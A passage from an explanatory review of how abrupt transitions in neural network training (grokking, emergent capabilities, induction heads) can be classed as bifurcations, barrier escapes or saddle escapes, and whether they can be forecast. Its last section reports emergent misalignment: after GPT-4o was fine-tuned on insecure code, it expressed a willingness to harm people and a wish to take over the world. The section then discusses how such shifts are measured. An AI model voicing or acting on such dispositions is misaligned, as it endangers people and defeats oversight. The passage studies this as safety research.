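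The best evidence for the pitchfork comes from experiments in which Yang both raised and lowered β. On artificial data, the centres separated about 30% above β_c as β rose and merged within 4% of β_c as β fell. The late separation is the delay expected when a system leaves an unstable equilibrium. With a trained image network held fixed, lowering β brought the centres back together along the same path they had followed when separating, so there was no sign of hysteresis.

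The equation omits an ε² term that appears when the probe's loss is expanded one step further. This term is proportional to the skewness of the activity in its widest direction. It vanishes if there are two centres or the activity is symmetric, but Yang mostly used ten centres. With three or more centres and skewed activity, the bifurcation is transcritical and a small jump is possible.

#### Language models and images

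The probe showed no crossing in the raw activity of Pythia-160M, a small language model, because β was already about 13 times β_c at the start. Yang therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activity pattern as a combination of a few learned directions, called atoms. Yang kept the language model fixed and trained the main version of the autoencoder, which had 2,048 atoms, for 20,000 steps.

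To measure whether an atom had acquired a linguistic meaning, Yang took the 100 words or word fragments that activated it most and calculated its purity, the share belonging to their most common part of speech. The rank correlation between atoms' purity at a given step and at the end of training was 0.03 at step 46. It rose to 0.16 at step 261, where Yang places the onset of the bifurcation, then to 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. The tenth of atoms with the highest purity at step 1,000 finished with an average purity of 0.82 and the lowest tenth with 0.47, compared with 0.22 for randomly chosen words. The "lottery" in the title refers to this early sorting. For autoencoders with 256 to 8,192 atoms, the correlations at step 1,000 were between 0.26 and 0.41.

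The early ranking helps predict which atoms will be pure, but it is weaker evidence for a pitchfork, because features that form gradually and keep their identity would also produce a steadily rising correlation. Yang also defines the onset by a peak in the scatter within word classes rather than by when β passes β_c.

The image tests used DINO and SimCLR, two methods that learn from unlabelled pictures. In the DINO run on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, β/β_c rose to about 1,200 by epoch 35 (35 passes through the training data) and fell to about 40 by epoch 300, while the classes kept separating. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds, the ratio was about 50 before training began. Separation thus improved as the ratio rose in the autoencoder, but as it fell in the image networks. The theory allows both, so these results do little to test it.

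Yang also tested the ratio as a warning of failed training. When DINO ran without one of its safeguards against collapse, the ratio diverged from that of a healthy run at epoch 2, and the accuracy of its clusters diverged at epoch 10. The final accuracy was about 25%, against 55% for the healthy run. But training on smaller batches of images also changed the ratio at epoch 2, and that run reached a final accuracy of about 70%. The early change in the ratio therefore didn't show whether training would go better or worse. Yang ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds for divergence afterwards.

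#### Modular arithmetic

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Yang trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The training set contained 30% of the possible sums, and Yang ran each setting three times.

| Weight decay | β passes β_c at about | Correct answers to new sums at about |
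|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Step 37 | Step 8,900 |
| 0.3 | Step 36 | Step 38,150 |
| 0.1 | Step 36–37 | Step 147,000 |
| 0 | Step 36 | Not within 50,000 steps |

Yang concludes that the network becomes able to generalise within about 40 steps and then spends thousands of steps near a saddle, until weight decay drives it away. The crossing therefore happens early, but it is a poor warning of grokking because it happens equally early in runs that never generalise.

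The pitchfork equation does not explain the wait before generalisation. It predicts faster separation the further β is above β_c, but β was already about 20 times β_c by step 100 of the standard run. Without weight decay, β reached about 430 times β_c, more than in any run that generalised. Yang adds a term for weight decay and finds that the waiting time scales roughly as weight decay to the power −1.23. This relation could help predict when a similar run will generalise, but the prediction is based on the weight decay setting, which is known before training starts, and not on the bifurcation.

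Even with the added term, the equation does not imply an endless wait without weight decay, because it still contains growth at the rate β − β_c. The runs without weight decay were too short to show whether the wait is endless. They lasted 50,000 steps, about a third as long as the runs with a weight decay of 0.1 needed.

### Bifurcations as a network becomes nonlinear

Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, derives transcritical and pitchfork forms from the shape of the loss. The control parameter is the nonlinearity λ of the activation function, the operation that each hidden unit applies to its input z:

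h(z) = (1 − λ)z + λσ(z).

At λ = 0 the network is linear, and at λ = 1 it uses the ordinary activation function σ, such as tanh. Alexander follows a minimum of the loss as λ increases and asks when it stops being a minimum.

A linear network with more weights than it needs has many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Weight decay gives the loss a small curvature α in these directions. If increasing λ reduces the smallest curvature to zero, the minimum becomes unstable. Close to that point, the equilibria satisfy an equation in one variable,

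k₁μx + k₂x² + k₃x³ = 0,

where μ is the distance of λ from its critical value and x is the displacement from the original solution. If k₂ is not zero, the bifurcation is transcritical. If a symmetry makes k₂ vanish, it is a pitchfork. A fold cannot appear because the derivation assumes that the original solution continues on both sides, and Alexander acknowledges that without this assumption the typical case would be a fold.

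In a computed example with ten hidden units, five inputs and α = 0.004, the smallest curvature reached zero at λ ≈ 0.72. The coefficients were k₂ = −0.0014 and k₃ = 0.104. The quadratic term is small because tanh is nearly linear around zero. The bifurcation is strictly transcritical, but its jump, to x ≈ 0.0135, is so small that it is almost indistinguishable from a supercritical pitchfork. The loss changed smoothly through the bifurcation, and Alexander calls it a "spectral event, not a loss jump", meaning that it is visible only in the curvatures.

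The crossing also depends on the width of the network. With the same α, it moved from λ = 0.37 for three hidden units to 0.99 for 15, and networks with 20 or more had no crossing. Practical networks are usually much wider, so they would need weaker weight decay for this bifurcation to occur.

The formula for the crossing also has a gap, because Alexander derives it by treating the network's remaining errors as negligible, and the crossing cannot happen without them. The curvature of the loss has three parts: a term from the squared sensitivity of the outputs, which is never negative; a term proportional to the remaining errors; and α. Only the error term can push the curvature below α, so a network that fits its data perfectly cannot have this bifurcation. The computer-checked proofs cover the flat directions and the curvature α, but not the crossing.

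The main objection is that λ stays fixed during ordinary training. The derivation compares the minima of different networks, so it applies to jumps between runs. A sudden drop in the loss within one run needs another explanation, such as escape from a saddle.

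## The view that training jumps are folds or escapes over a barrier

A network that starts near a saddle begins to move away at once, however slowly, because the saddle is already unstable. Some researchers argue that other jumps in training are discontinuous, and that in these the old state either disappears at a fold or stays stable until noise carries the network over a barrier to a better state.

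### The slow region that a fold leaves behind

Just past a fold there is no equilibrium, but the system still slows down where the equilibria used to be. For a system that escapes upwards, the normal form is

x′ = m + x²,

where m is now the distance past the fold. Since dt = dx/(m + x²), the passage from far below zero to far above it takes π/√m. This is 31 time units at m = 0.01 and 314 at m = 0.0001. The system spends half of that time between −√m and √m. Mathematicians call this slow region the ghost of the fold.

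A system passing through a ghost does not undo a push, though the ghost is easy to mistake for a stable state. At m = 0.01, an upward push of 0.05 from the centre ends the passage 4.6 time units sooner. The slope of the right-hand side is 2x, so the difference between two neighbouring runs shrinks before the centre and grows after it. Anyone who treated this shrinking as recovery would see the recovery rate fall to zero at the centre, about 16 time units before the escape, although m never changes.

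### Networks that learn to wait

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so its activity changes over time even when its weights are fixed. Either the equilibria of the activity or the equilibria of the weights can therefore bifurcate. The weights are the control parameter in the first kind of bifurcation. The two-weight network is an example of the second kind, and its control parameter is the strength of the pattern minus the weight decay. Research on recurrent networks mostly concerns the first kind.

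Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, use a ghost to explain why recurrent networks often learn memory tasks abruptly. Their simplest model has one activity variable, x, which starts at zero and follows x′ = r + x², and one trainable number, r. The model has to stay silent for a time T and then respond before 2T. The activity starts at the centre of the ghost, so it escapes after π/(2√r), half the full passage time. The loss is how long the output is wrong, which is |T − π/(2√r)| if the response comes before 2T. The best value of r is therefore π²/(4T²).

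With T = 100, the researchers started r at ten times its best value and saw the loss fall abruptly around epoch 1,500. The slope of the loss is π/(4r^1.5), so the steps grow as r shrinks. Solving the equation for r at their learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ gives this course:

| Epoch | r ÷ best value | Time before the response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 68 |
| 770 | 7.6 | 36 | 64 |
| 1,270 | 5.0 | 45 | 55 |
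| 1,512 | 2.0 | 71 | 29 |
| 1,535 | 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

The fold is at r = 0, and r stays positive throughout, so the loss drops without any bifurcation. If r gets too close to the fold, falling below a quarter of its best value, the response comes after 2T. The loss is then flat, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Dinc and colleagues calculate that this happens at learning rates above 3π⁴/(32T⁵), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100, and their simulations agree. Doubling the waiting time T divides this limit by 32.

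The same pattern appeared in a network of 100 neurons whose connections confine the dynamics to one dimension. Its loss dropped sharply while its activity kept a single equilibrium. At a higher learning rate, the network crossed a fold and stopped learning. In a two-dimensional network that had to remember a cue, the first drop in loss came with a bifurcation that created two stable states, and the second came with two ghosts that delayed the response. Networks without these restrictions also formed ghosts, but the detailed evidence comes from representative runs, so it does not show how common the mechanism is.

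In the simple model, the growing delay before the response adds no warning beyond what the loss gives, because before the jump the loss is T minus that delay. The equation still helps predict when the jump will come, because it implies that the delay to the power −5 falls linearly with the epoch number. An observer at epoch 770 could extrapolate that line to predict a jump at about epoch 1,540, whereas a straight line through the loss would put it near epoch 11,000.

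### Memories that appear and vanish

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, studied bifurcations that do create new stable states. In a Hopfield network, each memory is a stable equilibrium of the network's activity, which the network recalls by settling there from a partial or distorted cue. Their network had 81 neurons and strengthened the connections between neurons that were active together. They showed it six random patterns in turn, for 12 time units each, and repeated the series for 6,000 time units.

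To find the memories at a given stage, they froze the weights, switched off the input and looked for stable equilibria of the activity. They found that bifurcations create and destroy memories. The same bifurcations caused abrupt forgetting while the network learned one set of patterns and after it switched to another.

The equations limit which bifurcations can occur. They stay the same when all activities change sign, so the silent state can lose stability in a pitchfork that creates a pattern and its mirror image. An equilibrium that already represents a pattern lacks this symmetry, so it would normally vanish at a fold. The weights respond about 300 times more slowly than the activity, much as grazing pressure changes slowly compared with grass. These are good conditions for an ordinary early-warning signal. With the weights frozen, a memory close to its fold should recover slowly from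 small disturbances.

In networks that learn by gradient descent, slow recovery can speed up training. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, analyse how strongly a network's activity responds to a small change in its weights. Such a change pushes the activity at every time step. If each step retains 90% of the earlier effect, the total levels off at ten times a single push. At a bifurcation the earlier effect doesn't fade, so after 100 steps the total is 100 times a single push. The gradient grows with this total and concentrates on the one direction in which the activity recovers slowly (two for the stepwise counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation). Parts of the task that need this direction improve quickly, while others may stall or get worse.

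In one experiment, a network learned to imitate another network's activity, and its loss fell sharply as the activity went through a supercritical pitchfork. The activity changes continuously at this type of bifurcation, so the type of bifurcation in the activity does not determine whether the loss will jump. Researchers can measure the amplification during training, although Hazelden and Shea-Brown caution that a peak in it need not mark an exact bifurcation.

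### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, to the formation of droplets in a vapour. They add noise to gradient descent and train until the probability distribution of the weights stops changing. Their control parameters are the noise, the amount of data and the network's width, but not training time.

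In the first model, the target depends on one direction in the input, and the order parameter is the overlap of a neuron's weights with that direction. The negative logarithm of an overlap's probability can be drawn as a landscape whose height is multiplied by the number of inputs. With 150 inputs, a valley 0.1 higher than the deepest one is about three million times less likely, so nearly all neurons are in the deepest valleys. Before the transition, the deepest valley is at zero overlap. At the transition, two other valleys, near 1 and −1, become equally deep.

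The theory predicts this transition at n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN) ≈ 30.2, where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the width, σ² the noise and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. In their experiment, this corresponds to σ² ≈ 0.18. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes and found a transition near that value, which was sharper in larger networks.

Over a range of noise levels, some neurons have jumped and others have not, because each neuron that learns the target reduces the remaining error, and with it the pressure on the others to change. In the second model, which adds numbers modulo 401, this mixed phase runs from σ² ≈ 0.227 to 0.175, and the error falls by 30% across it. The network's error thus falls over a range of noise levels even though each neuron changes abruptly, as in Chaddah's container of many small compartments that freeze one by one.

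In the second model, the curvature of the valley at zero does not change as the transition approaches, so a neuron's ordinary fluctuations give no warning. Rubin and colleagues suggest looking for outliers among the weights instead. Their theory explains a jump between networks trained under different conditions, but it does not predict how long one network will train before it generalises. Their main calculations also use an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance.

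### Escape from a trap made by weight decay

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, address the wait directly. The trap they describe appears in a network that multiplies three equal weights u and should learn to multiply its input by c. With weight decay g, it follows

u′ = u²(c − u³) − gu.

When u is small, weight decay is proportional to u and the learning effect to u², so decay is stronger and the zero state is stable however small g is. (With two weights, both effects are proportional to u, and the zero state becomes unstable as soon as c exceeds g.) For c = 0.8, a fold at g ≈ 0.351 creates a second stable state, in which the network has learned. Below that value of g, a barrier separates the two states.

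Their own network had three layers, 170 weights and two patterns to learn, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. As they changed the weight decay slowly, the error jumped at 0.42 and 0.36. The formula for the fold gives 0.41 and 0.35. They then trained networks under identical conditions from three starting points, with 50 runs for each:

| Starting point | Time until the network knew both patterns |
|---|---|
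| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Trapped with one pattern learned | About 5,500 epochs |
| Trapped with neither pattern learned | More than 10,000 epochs, in two stages |

The outcome after a few thousand epochs thus depends on the network's history, which is the evidence for hysteresis. Ersoy and Wiesner do not show a full loop in which they lower the weight decay and raise it again. They also put the networks into the traps deliberately, whereas ordinary grokking starts from random weights. In their experiments, networks that started from random weights learned within about ten epochs.

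It is also unclear which state had the lower total loss, because the text gives the weight decay in these runs as 0.32 but a figure caption gives 0.03. By the equation above, learning the weaker pattern lowers the total loss only if the weight decay is below about 0.295. The learned state is therefore clearly better at 0.03, but at 0.32 noise should carry a network out of it more easily than into it.

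In these runs, training and test error fell together. To reproduce the usual gap between them, the researchers trained a trapped network on only 25 examples. It stayed on a plateau for about 1,500 epochs, and then the test error fell sharply. But the stated batch size was 64, so unless the batches repeated examples, each one held the whole training set and there was no sampling noise to carry the network over a barrier.

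### Why the waiting time is random

Gradient descent is noisy because each step uses only a small batch of examples. The strength of this noise, T, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The mean time to cross a barrier of height E is roughly

τ = τ₀e^(E/T),

so it is very sensitive to the noise. If the barrier is eight times the noise level, halving the noise makes the wait about 3,000 times longer.

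The barrier and the noise stay constant before the network escapes, so the chance of escape is the same in every epoch. With a mean wait of 5,500 epochs, a tenth of runs would escape within 580 epochs and another tenth would take more than 12,700. A run that had not escaped after 5,500 epochs would still take another 5,500 on average.

Slowing down need not precede such an escape. In the three-weight network, the recovery rate of the zero state equals g, which stays constant during training, so variance and autocorrelation should not rise until the escape is under way. The recovery rate does help compare runs with different settings. For small g, the barrier is about g³/(2c²), so halving the weight decay halves the recovery rate and cuts the barrier to about an eighth.

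Ersoy and Wiesner tested the formula by measuring escape times in 50 runs at each of five learning rates. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in the inverse of the learning rate, with R² = 0.991 (a perfect fit would give 1). This is weaker evidence for a barrier than it seems, because any process takes more epochs at a lower learning rate, and a simple inverse relation with no barrier would give R² = 0.91 at the same five rates. The slope implied a barrier of 0.15, but they calculate a barrier of only 0.003 along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

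### Do the delays in grokking look like escapes?

In grokking on modular addition, weaker weight decay lengthens the delay before generalisation, whereas it should shorten the delay if weight decay creates the trap. Yang's networks generalised much later when weight decay was lower. Kataria also found longer delays with weaker weight decay in a 2026 study of 384 network configurations, summarised in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, 2026). In that study, the delay varied as the learning rate to the power −0.5, a much weaker dependence than the exponential one that a high barrier implies.

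Opus and Lu trained 64 networks on addition modulo 113, in four groups of 16 with different random starts. Three groups trained on 25%, 30% or 40% of all sums, and the fourth trained on random answers as a control. Their planned comparison of the trained weights failed because of a programming fault, which does not affect the training times. With 40% of the sums, all 16 runs generalised and ended between epochs 4,372 and 26,838. These times include 1,000 epochs of sustained high accuracy. This wide spread fits random escape, but differences between the starting weights could also produce it.

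The runs with 30% of the sums are harder to reconcile with escape. None succeeded before epoch 31,063, but 11 of the 16 did before the limit of 40,000. If the chance of escape had been the same in every epoch, the probability of all 11 successes coming so late would be far below one in a million. Something must have changed slowly during the first 30,000 epochs, even if the last step was a random escape.

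In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove that, with small weight decay, training first fits the data quickly and then drifts slowly towards smaller weights, among solutions that fit equally well. The drift takes a time of order one divided by the weight decay. In the two-weight network with c = 1, for example, the weights 10 and 0.1 already give the correct product, but a² − b² shrinks as e^(−2gt). It falls from 100 to 1 in 2,300 time units at g = 0.001 and in 23,000 at g = 0.0001. This drift has no barrier and needs no noise, and an observer can follow it long before the test error changes. It also correctly predicts that stronger weight decay shortens the delay, although the measured delays do not follow the inverse law exactly.

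### Slow relaxation, as in a glass

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also rejects the view that grokking is a first-order transition. A liquid that cools very quickly becomes a glass, whose disordered structure then relaxes slowly towards a more stable one. The paper compares memorisation to the fast cooling and generalisation to the slow relaxation.

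They treat the training loss as energy and define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. They argue that if grokking were a first-order transition, a barrier where this volume is very small should separate the memorising and generalising states. They sampled the volumes for small transformers on arithmetic modulo 67 and found no such barrier. Generalising solutions occupied far more volume than the states that ordinary training passed through. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) builds on this account with a method that swaps parameters to bypass memorisation.

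The result rules out a scarcity of intermediate states, but not every kind of barrier. Training loss and test accuracy reduce many thousands of weights to two numbers, so even if many states have intermediate accuracy, the loss may still have to rise on the way from a particular memorising network to any of them.

Zhang and colleagues designed an optimiser to seek high-entropy states. It nearly eliminated the delay and often found large-weight solutions that generalised, so a network does not have to shrink its weights to generalise. Weight size may track progress under ordinary training with weight decay, but it is not a universal warning sign.

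### Testing whether grokking is a transition at all

A gradual change can also produce a steep curve, so steepness alone does not establish a phase transition. Physicists distinguish the two by comparing systems of different sizes. As the system gets larger, the change keeps getting sharper and the fluctuations keep growing at a true transition, whereas both level off in a smooth crossover.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to addition modulo a prime p, with p as the size and the fraction of sums in the training set as the control parameter. Their order parameter m is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of the network's internal activity in its five strongest directions to the variance in all the others, and m rises when the activity becomes organised. They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes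 and ten training fractions, then examined the region around the change more closely with primes from 149 to 397.

For each combination they calculated the Binder ratio,

1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote an average over the 50 runs. At a transition, the curves for different sizes should cross at the same value of the control parameter. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first set and 0.42 in the second. The largest fluctuations also kept growing with p. A power law described this growth better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 points on the Akaike criterion, which is strong support between these two options.

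It is still unclear whether the transition is first-order or continuous. At a first-order transition, some runs should be organised and others not, which can make the Binder ratio strongly negative. In the second set, its extrapolated minimum was −0.67 ± 0.11. A mixture in which a fifth of the runs have a large m and the rest have m near zero would give this value. But a distribution with one peak and a long tail can also make the ratio strongly negative (an exponential distribution gives −1), and Bi and colleagues found only one peak in their runs. In the first set, the extrapolated minimum was close to zero, which suggests a continuous transition.

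The Binder ratio also depends on where m is zero, which depends on how many directions count as the strongest. The results were similar with three directions and weaker with ten.

Bi and colleagues think a finite-size transition explains their results more naturally than general glassy slowness. But they tested the state of networks near the end of training, which stopped after at most 40,000 steps. At a training fraction of 0.4, this allows about 2,300 passes through the data for p = 149 but only 325 for p = 397. Some of the networks they counted as disorganised might have generalised later, so the boundary may partly reflect how long generalisation takes.

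## What measurements show about jumps in capability and disposition

A bifurcation, a barrier or a saddle could each produce a loss curve with a long plateau and a sudden drop, so the curve's shape alone cannot show which one caused it. The three explanations imply different results when an experimenter changes the settings, repeats the run or disturbs the network.

### What each account predicts

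| Account | New behaviour at its onset | If the parameter is reversed | Spread of onset over random seeds | Oscillation | Slowing down beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Finite jump | Jumps back at a different value | Narrow if noise is weak | No | Yes, recovery rate falls as the square root of the distance |
| Supercritical pitchfork | Grows from zero, as the square root of the distance | Retraces its path | Narrow, but the sign of the new state is random | No | Yes, in proportion to the distance |
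| Transcritical | Grows from zero, in proportion to the distance | Retraces its path | Narrow | No | Yes, in proportion to the distance |
| Supercritical Hopf | Cycle grows from zero | Retraces its path | Narrow | Yes, before and after | Yes, in proportion to the distance |
| Escape over a barrier | Finite jump | Old state returns late or not at all | Wide, with a standard deviation about equal to the mean | No | No |
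| Escape from a saddle | Fast growth to a finite size | No parameter changes during the run | Depends on the starting weights | No | No, the deviation grows from the start |

The transcritical row applies to quantities that cannot be negative, such as the strength of a learned pattern. At a subcritical pitchfork or subcritical Hopf bifurcation, the system jumps and shows hysteresis, as it does at a fold. An experimenter has to vary a setting and let the network settle each time to test for any of the bifurcations, and has to repeat the same run with many seeds (the random numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data) to test for an escape.

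Random timing is weaker evidence for a barrier than it seems, because the time to leave a saddle also varies with the starting weights. In the two-weight network, tripling the starting weights from 0.001 shortens the halfway time only from 6.9 to 5.8 time units, and dividing them by three lengthens it only to 8.0. With three equal weights, the same changes shorten the time from about 1,000 to 330 or lengthen it to 3,000.

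### Capabilities that appear at random times

Transformers use attention to set how strongly each earlier token (a word or word fragment) influences a prediction. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of influence. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced sudden new abilities to changes in these patterns. They examined five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, using ten random seeds for each size.

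In one task, the model sees a series of numbers, then the same series without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. Models of the same size reached this point at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models reached it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes reached it.

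To find the cause, the researchers compared that checkpoint with the one before it. They inserted the attention pattern of one head from the later model into the earlier model and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could therefore already do the rest of the task and lacked mainly the attention patterns.

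The same thing happened in a small transformer that had to output 16 bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. Its loss fell in steps. The researchers examined one step closely and found that it occurred when two attention heads together learned which inputs mattered for one output. The order in which the network learned the outputs varied with the random seed. When the researchers added a bias towards the correct attention pattern, the plateaus vanished and the network learned almost at once.

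These results locate the bottleneck but do not determine the type of transition. The bias could have started the network farther from a saddle or already past a barrier. For most of training, the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a smooth rise over a few hundred steps would look the same as a finite jump. Ten seeds per size are also too few to tell whether the waiting times come from a barrier or from a saddle with varied starting weights.

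### Whether a coarse score creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many abilities of language models appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

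Baherwani and colleagues removed the effect of all-or-nothing scoring by plotting the probability of a single correct token. That probability stayed very small and then jumped between two checkpoints. A plot of probability can still hide early progress, though, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is too small to see on it.

A logarithmic measure avoids that problem. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much better Pythia models predict a random sequence when it appears a second time. The advantage rose from 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) after about 1.07 billion tokens of training to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion. At 9.7 nats, the models gave repeated tokens a probability about 16,000 times higher than on first appearance. Coarse scoring does not explain this change, though it is a good reason to distrust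 a benchmark curve.

### The kind of attention affects the kind of transition

An induction head lets a model predict repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in a text, the model predicts B after the next A. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the position after it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a network with one attention layer learns this copying step, with the number of training sequences as the control parameter. It uses two order parameters, the strength of uniform attention to all positions and the strength of attention to the previous position.

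One study compared softmax attention with linear attention. Softmax attention, which most language models use, turns scores into positive weights that add up to one, and linear attention leaves out that step. With linear attention, the network first ignored the context. Uniform attention then grew continuously from zero, starting at about 23 sequences according to the theory. Reversing the signs of both order parameters leaves the equations unchanged, so this is a supercritical pitchfork. Copying gradually replaced uniform attention at several hundred sequences, without a second bifurcation. With softmax attention, the copying strength jumped at about 300 sequences, and the loss dropped with it. In both cases, networks trained in the ordinary way agreed closely with the theory.

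The softmax result rules out a supercritical pitchfork or transcritical bifurcation as the number of sequences increases. In the theory, two valleys are equally deep at the transition, as at the freezing point of water, and the original valley remains stable. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying has no precursor and is intrinsically unpredictable from measurements.

That conclusion is too strong for the networks they trained, which mostly saw sequences of 25 tokens. With noise and weight scales that reproduce their reported thresholds, their formula predicts that the curvature of the old valley falls by about 80% before the transition, so the variance of fluctuations in the copying strength should grow about fivefold. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, the same formula predicts a fall of only about 10%, so the warning does fade as sequences get longer.

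Lavie and colleagues did not test for hysteresis, which would require further training a network that already copies on fewer and fewer sequences. All their softmax networks reached the deeper valley, so none stayed trapped in the old one. Some linear networks ended in a shallower valley, but those runs are excluded from the reported results.

Their theory concerns the state that training eventually reaches, so the jump within a single run needs separate evidence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) derives the forces that act on a simplified transformer before it forms an induction head. Weak statistical regularities in the data push the model steadily towards the solution, and the transition does not depend on a rare fluctuation. This suggests that the model escapes from a saddle rather than crossing a barrier.

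### Forecasting one run at a time

Howe used the link between the two heads to forecast when individual networks would learn to continue repeated sequences. The main experiment used 30 small transformers trained on an artificial language with identical settings but different seeds. They learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer attended strongly enough to the previous token, which happened 825 to 1,125 steps before the network learned the ability, with a median of 975.

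The order of the alarms across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which the ability appeared (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss predicted that order equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected jumps already under way. After calibration on half the runs, forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the time the ability appeared in all 15 remaining runs.

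To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not acquire the ability, either because their language contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on a wider network and on a different artificial language. It correctly predicted when the ability would appear in ten of ten runs with the wider network and nine of ten with the other language.

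The alarm failed completely in a language designed to defeat it. In that language the previous token was useful for ordinary prediction, so the head formed even in the ten networks that could not learn to continue repetitions, and the alarm went off in all ten. Howe then changed the rule to also require a small, simultaneous improvement on repeated sequences. This combined alarm stayed silent in all ten networks and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the networks that did acquire the ability. Across the whole project, the appropriate alarm stayed silent in all 33 networks without the ability. That is encouraging, but with 33 cases the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 9%.

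The fixed warning time of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the event 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. The alarm's relative timing stayed nearly constant, typically at 84% of the time to the event. A forecast based on this proportion was correct in all five new runs. Part of this regularity is unsurprising, because halving the learning rate should roughly double every duration in training. Howe has no established explanation for the 84% figure.

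The precursor here is a specific mechanism unrelated to slowing down, and Howe did not measure how fast the network recovers from disturbances. To build such an alarm, researchers need to know beforehand which internal component the ability depends on, and for most abilities they do not. In Howe's experiments on grokking, a general-purpose probe that did not rely on this knowledge seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it turned out to respond mainly to the experimenter's changes to training.

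The timing is evidence against a fixed barrier. If the chance of escape were the same at every step, with a mean wait of about 6,500 steps, only about one run in ten would jump between steps 5,650 and 7,400, but all 30 did. The gap after the alarm is also too regular for such an escape. The timing would better fit either a network that passes one saddle when it learns to attend to the previous token and another when it forms the induction head, or a barrier that shrinks steadily during training.

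### Emergent misalignment

Sudden changes can also affect a model's disposition. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world.

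The usual misalignment score is especially open to the objection that a coarse score can make a steady change look like a jump. In the version used in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), another language model rates each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily from 75 to 60 to 45 to 30. The share of misaligned answers then rises from 0.1% to 2% to 16% to 50%. Rao and colleagues point out that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure comparable to the probability of a correct token.

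#### Order parameters and the gradient peak

Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the overall change in a model's behaviour into several aspects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch found alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and deteriorated last, after shifts in style and persona had peaked. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that the behaviour changed well after a peak in gradient size.

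A gradient peak could serve as a warning of a later change in behaviour, but the delay between them does not show that two separate transitions took place. In the two-weight network, the gradient is largest at about t = 6.6, when the learned product is a third of its final value. A behaviour that appears only once the product reaches 90% of that value would follow at t = 8.0, although the peak and the behaviour are both part of one smooth escape from a saddle.

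Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the transition in the weights. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition formed from the product of two vectors. This was enough to cause emergent misalignment. During training, the adapter's direction turned sharply at about the time the model became misaligned. To detect such a turn, one compares the adapter's change over the five steps before a given moment with its change over the five steps after.

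Rao and colleagues repeated the measurement on a model with 14 billion parameters that they trained on risky financial advice. They saw one sharp turn near step 200, but it did not coincide with the onset of misalignment, and later phases of training showed irregular waves. Part of the comparison is loose because they measured the turn in the rank-1 adapter and misalignment in a larger one. Still, the result means the turn is not yet a dependable sign. In any case, a sharp turn would be consistent with a saddle, a fold or a barrier.

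#### Training the behaviour away again

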